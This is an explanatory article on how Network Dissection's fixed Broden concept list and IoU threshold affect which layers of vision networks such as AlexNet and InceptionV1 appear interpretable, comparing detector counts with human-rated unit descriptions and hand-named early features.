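# How Fixed Concept Labels Affect Which Layers of a Vision Network Look Interpretable

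## How units are scored against a list of concepts

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of an object or the kind of place in a photograph. It works in stages called layers, each containing many small pattern-matching components called units. Training determines what each unit responds to, so nobody knows this in advance. One way to find out is to run thousands of images through the network and check whether a unit responds to something with a name, such as the colour red or a dog. Researchers call a unit that passes this check interpretable.

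People can check units by eye, but this is slow for a network with thousands of them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the check by comparing units with a dataset of images already labelled from a fixed list of concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) then compared layers within four networks and found more units matching objects and scenes in the late layers than in the early ones. This fits the common view that these networks detect simple features first and recognisable things later. But a fixed list may have better names for the units in one layer than for those in another, in which case part of the trend comes from the list.

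### Units, activation maps and depth

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer processes the grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. Repeating this across the image produces a new, usually coarser grid called the filter's activation map. Its values, called activations, are high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. A "unit" is one filter together with its map.

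AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of this research, has five convolutional layers, named conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. The conv1 filters slide over the image, and each later layer's filters slide over the maps that the previous layer produced, so a conv2 unit, for example, responds to arrangements of conv1 patterns. Depth is a layer's position in this chain, with early layers near the input image and late layers near the prediction.

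Each activation depends on only a limited region of the image, its receptive field. If every filter is three positions wide and moves one position at a time, a first-layer activation depends on a patch three pixels wide, a second-layer activation on five pixels, and a third-layer activation on seven. Real networks also shrink their maps between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. An early unit's patch therefore has room for an edge, a blob of colour or some texture, while a late unit's patch may hold an entire dog. Zhou and colleagues expected more complex concepts in late layers because networks are compositional, with each layer building its patterns from those in the layer before. We can't infer from either receptive field size or compositional structure how many units in each layer have a describable function.

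### The list: Broden

Bau and colleagues built the Broden dataset (short for "broadly and densely labeled") from five existing collections of annotated images, and added their own colour names. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, gives its size as 63,305 images. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes it as widely used in research on concept-based explanation, so its contents matter beyond the original experiments.

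| Category | Level | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | low | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |
| Texture | low | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Material | low | 32 | 1,703 | a region |
| Part | high | 234 | 854 | a region |
| Object | high | 584 | 491 | a region |
| Scene | high | 468 | 38 | the whole image |

One pixel can carry several labels. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel on a cat's left front leg, which is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". They merged synonyms, dropped positional words like "left", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A program, rather than a person, labelled the colours by giving each pixel the most probable of eleven everyday colour names, which is why the average colour label appears in about 94% of the images. The average scene label appears in 38 images.

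The low-level categories (colour, texture and material) have 90 entries in total, and the high-level ones (part, object and scene) have 1,286. These add up to 1,376, but both papers report 1,197 labels and neither explains the difference of 179. Some labels may be counted in more than one category. The code that Bau and colleagues released assigns each label a "primary" category, the one in which it occurs most, and this only makes sense if a label can belong to several. "Door", for example, might be both an object in a room and a part of a car. It would then appear twice in the table but only once in the total of 1,197. The code also adds a suffix to colour and scene names that keeps them separate from all others, so the duplicates are probably among the parts, objects and materials. Wherever the duplicates are, low-level names make up at most 90 of the 1,197 labels, or under 8%.

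Other researchers have used different lists. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) introduced Broden+, a reworked version of Broden for training a network. It keeps only objects found in at least 50 images and, according to *Concept Embedding Analysis*, has no colours. Anyone who scored units with that list would find no colour units at any depth. The labels can also be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists concepts with mislabelled example images in a version of Broden repackaged as image crops, but it doesn't show whether the errors were already in the original.

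### Scoring one unit

Network Dissection scores each unit on how well it outlines one concept in images. The method needs no training. It runs every Broden image through the network once and records each unit's activation map.

To turn the maps into outlines, the method next pools the activations of each unit $k$ from all positions in all images and finds the level $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit has its own level, so it doesn't matter that some units produce larger activations than others. This also means that every unit marks something, even a unit with no discernible function.

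An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing values by blending neighbouring ones. Wherever the enlarged map reaches $T_k$, the pixel belongs to the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. The annotation for a concept $c$ is a mask as well, $L_c(x)$. The score for the pair is the intersection over union, or IoU:

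$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars mean "number of pixels in", so the numerator is the number of pixels in both masks and the denominator is the number in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they share no pixels. The method sums both counts over the dataset before dividing, so each unit-concept pair gets a single score rather than an average of per-image scores.

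For each concept, the sums include only images with at least one label in that concept's category. Broden's sources annotated different things, so a photograph from the texture collection has no object labels even if a lamp is visible in it. Counting that photograph would penalise a lamp unit for responding correctly to the lamp.

Here is an invented example with four images of 36 pixels each and a unit that might respond to lamps.

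| Image | Unit's mask | Lamp pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Street, no lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Office | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Close-up of woven cloth | 5 | no object labels | left out | left out |

The IoU with "lamp" is 3 / (7 + 2 + 3) = 0.25. Including the cloth would lower it to 3/17, or about 0.18.

Suppose that all 11 pixels the unit marked are yellow, and that the four images contain 60 yellow pixels in total. Colour labels exist for every image, so "yellow" scores 11/60, or 0.18. "Lamp" still scores highest, even though every pixel the unit marked was yellow and several weren't lamps. The texture label "woven" covers the entire cloth image and scores 5/36, or 0.14, because the sums for textures leave out the bedroom and the street, where the unit also responded. The method therefore compares colour and texture scores directly, even though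 it scores colours on every image and textures only on a small set of close-ups.

### From scores to a count

The method computes a unit's IoU with every label and gives the unit the label that scores highest. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept. This threshold is lenient, since the overlap need only exceed 4% of the combined area. Even the units that Bau and colleagues chose to show on their project page score only 0.058 to 0.293. They found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is more reassuring for comparisons between networks than for comparisons between layers, where the kinds of label differ.

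The 0.5% cut-off has a larger effect on the kinds of label units receive, because it limits the scores for concepts that cover many pixels. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers a larger share $p$, even a unit that marks only that colour gets an IoU of at most about $0.005/p$. Eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% and the best possible score for it is about 0.055. For a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, the maximum falls below 0.04, so practically no unit can count as its detector. This limit doesn't affect lamps, which take up little of any image.

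Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off between 0.25% and 4% for conv5 of AlexNet. With looser cut-offs, more units received labels for colours and textures. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose cut-off the best label for both was "brown". They chose a tight cut-off to bring out what is specific about each unit. That is sensible for a late layer, but it means that a unit that detects only a common colour will almost certainly not be labelled for that colour.

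IoU can understate a unit's selectivity when a concept's label covers the whole image. A unit that responds only in kitchens, and marks one thirtieth of every kitchen photograph, is perfectly selective, but its IoU with "kitchen" is 0.033, too low to count as a match.

Bau and colleagues summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different labels that at least one unit matched. This can be far smaller than the number of detectors. For example, MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, an output page for one conv3 layer, lists nine units for "grass", which together add only one to the total. The list of concepts also limits how high the total can go. A layer made entirely of colour units can't have more than 11 unique detectors, and one that responds only to low-level concepts can't have more than 90, no matter how many units it has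 or how cleanly they respond.

### What a count is made of

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that scores depend on the list of concepts. They warned that if a unit matches a concept people understand "that is absent in Broden, then it will not score well for interpretability", and they planned to add more concepts. Zhou and colleagues later gave examples, including the corner of a room, which has no everyday name. Another is the leg of a wooden stool. Broden has only the broader label "chair", and the unit's small mask overlaps poorly with whole chairs. They added that the method scores each unit separately, so it misses concepts that several units represent together. *Net2Vec* (2018) found that such joint representation is common.

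It helps to write the problem as bookkeeping. Call a unit describable if people can look at the images that activate it most and write a phrase that other people accept. Then, for any layer:

share of units counted = (share describable) × (share of the describable units that receive a fitting label) + (share counted with a label that doesn't fit)

The share of units that the method correctly counts as interpretable is the share that are describable multiplied by the share of describable units that it matches correctly. False matches then raise the reported share. The share matched correctly can be no higher than the list's coverage, which is the share of describable units that have a fitting name on the list. It can be lower because the scoring may miss a unit even when the right name is on the list, as it would for a unit tuned to a very common colour.

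A trend with depth can come from any of the three quantities. Suppose people can describe 60% of the units in both an early layer and a late one, and false matches make up 10% of all units in each. If 40% of the describable early units and 70% of the describable late ones receive a fitting label, the counts are 34% and 52%. Interpretability appears to rise, although people can describe the same share of units in both layers. A change in the fitting share can also hide a real rise. If the describable share goes up from 50% to 80% while the fitting share falls from 80% to 50%, and false matches stay at 10%, the count is 50% in both layers.

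False matches are the hardest of the three to assess. Each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts and needs to reach 0.04 with only one of them. Bau and colleagues show a conv4 unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk". Whether that label is wrong or just narrow is a matter of judgement (they did ask people to judge the labels in AlexNet, layer by layer). Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how common false matches are. They replaced the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise places with random blends of all 256, in a way that preserved the layer's information exactly. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, so most matches depend on the particular units that training produced, but arbitrary blends still produce a fifth as many. Some of those may be genuine, since a random blend could respond to sky. The test covered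 only conv5, so it doesn't show whether false matches are more or less common in early layers.

### Which layers should the list favour?

There are two plausible guesses, and they point in opposite directions.

One view is that the list should favour early layers most, because simple features are few. Eleven colour names cover every pixel, so some name will always be at least roughly right for a unit that responds to a colour. No comparable list covers every object. Broden lists 584 objects, while ImageNet, the collection on which many of these networks train, has 1,000 classes, and a late unit may respond to something narrower than any class or to something nobody has named. If so, the list has too few labels for late layers, and the number of describable units rises more steeply with depth than reported.

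The opposite guess is that the early layers are the ones short of labels, and that the reported rise is partly an artefact. The table lists 90 low-level entries in Broden, but none of the six categories is for edges, orientations, curves or simple shapes. These features fit into a small receptive field, and people can easily name some of them, such as a diagonal line. On this view, the scoring rule also makes things worse for the colour labels that early layers do have.

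Researchers can't use detector counts to choose between the two explanations, because each count combines the three quantities. To separate them, people have to look at the units in every layer, write down what they see, and then check how often the list contains a label that fits as well as their description.

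## AlexNet: human descriptions compared with dataset labels, layer by layer

Bau and colleagues ran a study of this kind on AlexNet to validate Network Dissection's labels. They reported the results for each convolutional layer separately, although they weren't looking for a bias between layers. Zhou and colleagues later broke the same results down by type of concept. Together the two papers provide two of the three quantities in the bookkeeping: the share of units that people can describe, and how often people accept the Broden label of such a unit.

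### How people judged the labels

The study used an AlexNet trained to classify photographs from Places205, a collection of 2.4 million images in 205 categories such as kitchen and coast. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Zhou and others collected the human phrases before Network Dissection, for a 2015 paper. Three workers looked at the image patches that activated a unit most, and each wrote a short phrase and gave a confidence score. If the workers agreed, the researchers kept the most common phrase. Otherwise, they kept the one with the highest confidence. Raters then looked at each phrase beside the patches and voted on whether it was valid. The describable units are those whose phrases passed this vote.

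In the comparison, a rater saw fifteen images with the unit's most activating regions highlighted, along with one phrase, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. Zhou and colleagues randomly mixed human phrases with Network Dissection labels and didn't tell the raters which was which. A second group of raters judged the human phrases, so a phrase that had passed the first vote could still fail this one.

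This design favors the human phrases because only they had already passed a vote. It also leaves out every unit without a valid human phrase, which excludes 39 of the 96 units in conv1 and 62 of the 256 in conv5. Some of those units may have had a good Broden label, especially if it was a word like "lacelike" that three workers wouldn't have thought of. The study's count of units whose Broden label people would accept is therefore a minimum.

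The raters seem to have judged the best-scoring label of every describable unit, even where its IoU was below 0.04. Neither paper states this, but the conv1 figures imply it. Raters accepted the label for 44% of the 36 colour units, 26% of the 19 texture units and neither of the 2 object units. That makes 16 + 5 = 21 of the 57 describable units, or 37%, which matches the figure for the whole layer. The acceptance rates therefore measure label quality before the threshold removes any labels.

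### The depth trend with and without Broden labels

The last column of this table multiplies the describable share by the acceptance rate for Broden labels.

| Layer | Describable units | Human phrase accepted | Broden label accepted | Describable, with accepted Broden label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% | 22% of all units |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% | 28% |
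| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% | 54% |

From conv1 to conv5, the share of describable units rises from 59% to 76%, a factor of about 1.3. The share that are describable and also have an accepted Broden label rises from 22% to 54%, a factor of about 2.5. The second share rises faster because the acceptance rate for Broden labels nearly doubles. If raters had accepted 71% of the labels in conv1, as they did in conv5, the second share would start at 42% and also rise by a factor of about 1.3.

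Broden's labels account for only part of the difference between layers, because the human phrases also did better in conv5. When both kinds of phrase were put to the same vote, the second group accepted a human phrase for 49% of all units in conv1 and 69% in conv5, a rise of about 1.4-fold. The rise with Broden labels was about 2.5-fold.

Nearly all of the difference comes from conv1, where raters accepted only 45 Broden labels for every 100 human phrases they accepted. In the four later layers the figures are 74, 65, 72 and 78, with no strong trend. From conv2 to conv5, acceptance rises 1.8-fold with human phrases and 1.9-fold with Broden labels, which is practically the same. This study supports the claim that Broden labels describe the first layer poorly, but it gives little reason to think that labelling distorts the comparison between conv2 and conv5.

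The conv1 result is based on 57 units, so chance alone could move the 37% by about 12 percentage points in either direction. That is too little to close the 34-point gap to conv5, but it makes the factor of 2.5 fairly imprecise. The study also covers only one network.

### Does conv1 lack words?

Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in conv1 to Broden's list of concepts, saying its colour and texture concepts were enough to match good interpretations for only a minority of units there. The breakdown by type of concept makes this explanation less obvious. Each cell below gives the number of describable units, then the acceptance rates for human phrases and for Broden labels.

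| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36: 92%, 44% | 45: 80%, 53% | 44: 82%, 55% | 19: 84%, 42% | 12: 100%, 67% |
| Texture | 19: 68%, 26% | 53: 81%, 58% | 64: 83%, 42% | 72: 81%, 54% | 23: 96%, 39% |
| Object | 2: 50%, 0% | 22: 68%, 59% | 109: 84%, 57% | 127: 83%, 65% | 114: 90%, 75% |

Materials, parts and scenes account for the remaining units, of which conv1 has none and conv5 has 45.

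In conv1, raters accepted 47 human phrases and 21 Broden labels. Colour units account for 17 of the difference of 26. Colour is the category in which Broden is least likely to lack a suitable word, because its eleven colour names cover every pixel of every image. If these units really do respond to a colour, a missing word can't be the main reason for their bad labels.

The mix of concept types explains about a third of the gap in label acceptance between conv1 (37%) and conv5 (71%). Conv5 has fewer colour and texture units, whose labels are accepted less often on average. If each type of concept had its average acceptance rate over all five layers, so that only the mix differed, acceptance would be 51% in conv1 and 63% in conv5. The rest of the gap arises because labels for the same type of concept become more acceptable in later layers. Acceptance of object labels, for example, rises from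 59% in conv2 to 75% in conv5.

Textures are an exception to this pattern. Raters accepted 58% of the Broden labels for texture units in conv2 but only 39% in conv5, where they accepted 96% of the human phrases. Conv5 had just 23 texture units, but people evidently found them easy to describe, and Broden's 47 texture names mostly didn't describe them well.

### What counts as a colour unit

All of this depends on how units were classified as "colour units", which neither paper explains. If the category comes from the Network Dissection label, 44% means that more than half of the algorithm's colour labels were wrong. If it comes from the human phrase, 44% means that units people described in terms of colour often received a bad label, perhaps one that wasn't a colour.

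Network Dissection's online output suggests that the rater study categorised units by the human phrase rather than the algorithm's label. One MIT CSAIL page gives the best label for all 96 units in a conv1 layer, including those below the threshold, and only 13 of the labels are colours. That page may belong to one of the experiments with blended units, but MIT CSAIL's output for what appears to be conv1 of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet has only 10. The rater study has 36 colour units in the same layer. On MIT CSAIL's conv3 page, 15 units have a colour as their best label, against 44 colour units in the study. The study counts only describable units, so if its categories followed the algorithm's labels, it should have fewer colour units than the output pages, but it has about three times as many. The pages don't come from the network that people rated, but a difference between training runs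 is unlikely to be that large.

The categories probably follow the human phrases, but none of the six is for edges or shapes, even though Bau and colleagues refer to "the shapes and textures that emerge at lower layers". The six categories add up to exactly 57 units in conv1, so whoever sorted the phrases must have put one like "diagonal line" under one of the six, most likely colour or texture. If many of the 36 "colour" units in conv1 are really edge units, Broden does lack the words for them. The published figures fit this explanation as well as they fit a failure to choose the right colour.

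In at least one case, the list had a suitable word that Network Dissection didn't assign. Zhou and colleagues show a conv4 unit that people described as "windows" and Network Dissection labelled "chequered". Broden contains the label "windowpane", which is the best label for a unit in MIT CSAIL's conv5 output, but "chequered" had a higher IoU for the conv4 unit.

Raters judged only the one label that the algorithm had chosen for each unit, so 37% is a lower limit on coverage in conv1, and 71% is a lower limit in conv5. The study shows that Broden labelling works worse in the first layer, but it can't show how much of this is due to coverage. A more direct test of coverage would be to show raters the whole Broden list and ask whether any name on it fits the unit.

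### How a label's area limits its score

One rival explanation is that the activation cut-off limits colour scores. A colour that covers a share $q$ of all pixels can score at most $0.005/q$. This limit follows from the definition of the score, and neither paper reports it as a finding.

The rater study did not use the threshold, but the limit on the score still matters there because it can push the right label down the ranking. Suppose that white covers 20% of all pixels and that a unit responds only to white. The label "white" then scores at most 0.025. Texture labels can score much higher, because Network Dissection scores them only on images with texture labels, and each of the 47 names covers about 2% of that collection. A unit that marks 0.5% of those pixels could score up to about 0.24 with a texture label. A modest overlap with the "lacelike" images might give it 0.03, which would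 rank "lacelike" above "white". A rater looking at fifteen white patches would probably say that "lacelike" does not describe them.

The online output looks largely consistent with this argument. On MIT CSAIL's page for the ImageNet version, the colours that reach 0.04 in conv1 are red, yellow, purple and blue. White scores at most 0.03 and black at most 0.02. The best red unit scores 0.11, which is possible only if red covers less than about 5% of the pixels. Textures are the best label for 81 of the 96 units, mostly with scores around 0.02, but the maximum possible score for a common colour could be even lower.

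Neither brown nor grey is the best label for any unit on that page, the other conv1 page, the conv3 page or two conv5 pages. Brown does appear with a looser cut-off, as Zhou and colleagues found for units that respond to paintings and horses. This also fits, because raising the cut-off from 0.5% to 4% raises the limit for a common colour eightfold.

None of this proves that the limit caused the bad labels in conv1. Neither paper gives the share of pixels that each colour covers, and grey could be absent for another reason. A filter adds up weighted pixel values, so mid-range values seldom produce its largest sums. This explanation works less well for black and white. The limit also can't explain the poor labels of edge units, since no colour would have been the right label for them.

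### Small patches and hard-to-name textures

Another reason for conv1 to do badly is its small receptive field. AlexNet's filter sizes and strides imply that a conv1 activation depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide. The patch is 51 pixels wide for conv2, 99 for conv3, 131 for conv4 and 163 for conv5. It grows most, in relative terms, between conv1 and conv2, which is also where the acceptance of Broden labels improves most.

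An 11-pixel patch can show an edge between a dark square and a light one, but it is usually too small to show a chequered pattern. A unit that responds to such edges will still be active all over a picture of chequered cloth, so "chequered" can be its best label even though someone looking at the highlighted patches would see only edges. "Chequered" is the best label for 19 of the 96 conv1 units on MIT CSAIL's ImageNet page. Four others have the label "ball pit", a kind of scene, presumably because they respond to something common in ball pits, such as boundaries between bright colours.

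Imprecise outlines may also lower scores more for small features. One possible bias that Zhou and colleagues list for their method is that an enlarged activation map may be a few pixels out of place. Such a shift hardly affects the overlap with a bus, but for a unit that responds to a thin line, it may be as wide as the line itself. This would lower scores most in conv1, though it wouldn't matter for texture labels, which cover the entire image.

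Human language also limits how well units can be labelled. Raters accepted only 68% of the human phrases for texture units in conv1, compared with 92% for colour units. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people find low-level units, especially textures, harder to label than objects. No list of labels can do much for a texture that people struggle to describe. But this difficulty can't explain most of the shortfall in conv1, because it also affected the human phrases, which still did more than twice as well as the Broden labels.

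The human phrases aren't a perfect standard either. People described two conv1 units as objects, although almost no object fits into 11 pixels. They may have been describing what surrounded the patch. If this happened more often in conv1 than elsewhere, the 59% is somewhat too high, and the true rise in describable units is slightly larger than a factor of 1.3.

### Detector counts by layer

Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2 of AlexNet, and that more detectors for objects and parts appear in conv5. Zhou and colleagues saw object and scene detectors increase with depth in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The number of unique detectors also increased, so they concluded that interpretability as a whole increases with depth.

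People who had never seen Broden's list found the same progression from simple features to recognisable things that the Broden labels show. If the categories in the rater study follow the human phrases, colour units fall from 63% of the describable units in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%.

The increase in number is more doubtful. The pages for individual layers give these counts (the conv5 layer also has two material detectors):

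| Layer | Detectors | Unique detectors | Colour | Texture | Object, part or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10 of 96 (10%) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| conv3 | 101 of 384 (26%) | 38 | 3 | 57 | 41 |
| conv5 | 99 of 256 (39%) | 61 | 1 | 36 | 60 |

Between conv1 and conv5, the share of units that count as detectors nearly quadruples and the number of unique detectors grows tenfold. Conv5 has more than twice as many units, which explains part of the growth in unique detectors, but the number per unit still grows almost fourfold. These increases are much larger than the factor of 1.3 for describable units. The conv1 figure may be a little low if that page does show blended units. The ImageNet version has 13 detectors in conv1, or 14%, and from that starting point the share of detectors would roughly triple.

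MIT CSAIL lists complete conv5 results for what appear to be two longer-trained versions of the Places205 network. One has 99 detectors, and the other has 102 detectors with 64 different labels. In the rater study, people could describe 194 of the 256 units in this layer and accepted the Broden label for about 138. The standard count is therefore roughly half the number of units that people can describe.

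The rated network isn't one of these two. Its unit 13 responds to lamps, according to Bau and colleagues' project page, while both output pages give "building" as the best label for unit 13. Comparing its individual units with theirs would therefore be meaningless, but comparing totals is more reasonable because Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time.

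On that assumption, the threshold rejects at least 36 of the 138 conv5 units whose labels people accept (26%), and more if some of the 102 detectors have wrong labels. In conv1, people accepted 21 labels, but only 10 or 13 units pass, so the threshold rejects at least 8 of the 21 (38%). The higher proportion in conv1 suggests that the threshold makes the trend steeper, in addition to the effect of the poorer labels, but this estimate is rough because there are so few conv1 units.

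A unit can pass the threshold without having learned much. An MIT CSAIL page for conv3, apparently from a network after only nine training steps, lists 55 detectors among 384 units. That is 14% of the layer, compared with 26% on the other conv3 page. The normal training run had 300,000 steps, so these filters were still close to their random starting values. The 55 detectors share only 10 labels, and at least ten of the detectors are labelled "chequered". A nearly random filter may well respond to strong contrasts, so some people might accept that label, but it tells us little about what training has added.

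In conv5, too, training increased the variety of concepts detected more than the number of detectors. An early snapshot on another MIT CSAIL page already has 88 detectors, but they cover 29 concepts, compared with 61 concepts for the later 99 detectors and 64 for the later 102. At least ten of the early detectors are for grass and nine are for sky.

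## InceptionV1: early features that people named by hand

The AlexNet study couldn't show whether Broden lacks labels for first-layer units or Network Dissection picks the wrong labels. Another approach is to name what the early units respond to without using Broden's list, then check the names against it. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert and colleagues at OpenAI named early units in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network (also called GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet. They published their results in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021.

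### Sorting 1,056 units into families

The team examined the 1,056 units in the first five convolutional layers. For each unit, they looked at the images that activated it most, the weights connecting it to neighbouring layers, and a feature visualization, which is an image that a program builds from random noise by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. They grouped units that behaved alike into families, which often contained a dozen or so versions of the same pattern at different angles or in different colours.

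| Layer | Units | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (oriented edges), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | low frequency, Gabor-like, complex Gabor, colour contrast, multicolour, colour, hatch |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, colour contrast, several kinds of texture |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, high-low frequency, black and white, small circles and eyes, triangles, brightness gradients |
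| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, curves, circles, spirals, oriented fur, early heads |

The first layer is the simplest. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28 of its units, or 44%, are Gabor filters. Colour-contrast detectors bring the total to 85%, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the work. The other 15% didn't fit either family.

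Later layers divide into many smaller families. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2, the 15 high-low frequency detectors are 6% of mixed3a, and the 10 curve detectors are 2% of mixed3b. Many mixed3b units were hard to sort because they seemed to be partway to detecting some animal body part but still responded to many other things.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team had covered about 80% of early vision and said they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well. If both figures count the same thing, the team understood only about a quarter of the later units. They had started with the early layers and worked on them hardest, so this difference does not show that interpretability falls with depth.

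### Oriented edge filters

A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim. In its simplest form, the weight at position $(x, y)$ is

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

Here $\theta$ sets the angle of the stripes, $\lambda$ their spacing, $\varphi$ where light and dark fall, and $\sigma$ the size of the patch. The filter gives a large sum where the image has an edge at the same angle as the stripes and dark on the same side. In the first layer, anyone can check this by looking at the weights, which apply directly to pixels and so form a small picture of the pattern.

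The second layer, conv2d1, contains "complex" Gabor units that respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. Gabor filters in conv2d0 mostly come in pairs, with one the negative of the other. If the first produces the sum $a$, the second produces $-a$. The network sets negative sums to zero, so adding the two maps gives $\max(a,0) + \max(-a,0) = |a|$, which is large for both kinds of edge.

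Dey and colleagues tried to recover these properties automatically. They recorded activations at one random position in each of a million ImageNet images, used independent component analysis to find 16 directions in the data, and generated images along each direction. For both conv2d0 and conv2d1, some of the images changed in edge angle, edge spacing or light-dark order, and others in one of four colour contrasts. The researchers had expected all of these properties from the hand-sorted families. The method also recovered the known properties of an artificial set of 28 Gabor filters. But the researchers had to judge by eye what was changing in the images, and they warned that people tend to notice the changes they expect.

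### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested ten mixed3b units that appeared to respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They studied unit 379 most closely.

Without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves at the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. Images that strongly activated the unit almost always contained curves. But strong activations are rare, so the researchers also weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output.

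They attributed much of the remaining 45% to labelling errors, because many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves. They found the curves by generating pictures of whatever had activated the unit in each image. This evidence isn't fully independent, because they built the pictures from features in the previous layer, which also has curve detectors.

For a cleaner test, the researchers drew curves of varying orientation and curvature and plotted each unit's activation as a tuning curve, a graph of response against one property of the image. Each unit's response peaked at one orientation and fell off smoothly on both sides. The best drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the units' average for photographs, and changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect on the response.

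A unit that responds to any edge with the right slant would also respond to many curves, so the researchers drew angles too. Activation rose when either arm of the angle lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and was highest for the angle most like that curve. It rose further as they rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges at the right slant produced a partial response, as one might expect if the network builds curves from short edges. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

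Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Circuits*, 2021) worked out from the weights how earlier units combine into curve detectors, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the real units across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that they had understood the main mechanism, although the artificial version worked less well on colours and textures.

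### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance, so fine detail has a high frequency and a smooth gradient a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in mixed3a that respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. A typical trigger is a hummingbird's head feathers in front of a blurred background. The units also respond to frequency changes within a single object, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

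The researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units in the family covered all 360 degrees.

Most of the detectors' strong connections from conv2d2 came from two groups of units, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A detector has positive weights for the fine group on one side and negative weights on the other, with the reverse pattern for the coarse group. When the researchers tested the two groups on patterns with a single frequency, the responses depended mostly on frequency and hardly at all on angle. A detector's preference for an angle therefore comes from how its weights for the two groups are arranged in space.

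### Which families have a Broden label?

The Distill articles don't compare these families with Broden's list or score InceptionV1 on Broden. The matches below are judgements based on the names alone, so they can't show which label a particular unit would receive.

| Family | Closest colour, texture or material label | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | the eleven colour names | exact, if the colour is one of them |
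| Hatch textures | "crosshatched" | exact |
| Black and white | "black", "white", "grey" | approximate |
| Colour contrast | the colour on one side | approximate |
| Small circles | "dotted", "polka-dotted" | approximate |
| Spirals | "spiralled" | approximate |
| Oriented fur | "fibrous" | approximate |
| Gabor filters, complex Gabors, lines | "lined", "striped", "banded" | none |
| Curves, corners, triangles | | none |
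| High-low frequency | | none |
| Brightness gradients | | none |
| Object boundaries | | none |

Neither of the two families in conv2d0 has an exact match among Broden's labels. Mixed3a and mixed3b contain units for eyes and heads, which have Broden labels, but these are classed as parts, not as colours, textures or materials. Broden's low-level labels mostly describe surfaces, while many early units respond to where one surface ends or how a line bends, so those labels are not simply a list of what early layers detect.

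The label "lined" matches an edge filter only loosely because it leaves out the angle, which is the main thing the filter is selective for. A photograph of lined paper is still lined after you turn it by 90 degrees, but a filter for vertical edges that responded strongly before may now hardly respond. The label also covers every pixel of the photograph, including the blank paper between the lines.

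A filter can still reach the IoU threshold for such a label. Suppose a vertical-edge filter marks 0.5% of the pixels in the texture images, and about 2% of those images are labelled "lined". To reach an IoU of 0.04 with "lined", about a fifth of the marked pixels must fall in lined images, which is roughly ten times the share expected by chance. A filter could pass this test without responding to most lined images, and a horizontal-edge filter could pass it too. The two filters would then count as one unique detector, even though they detect different things.

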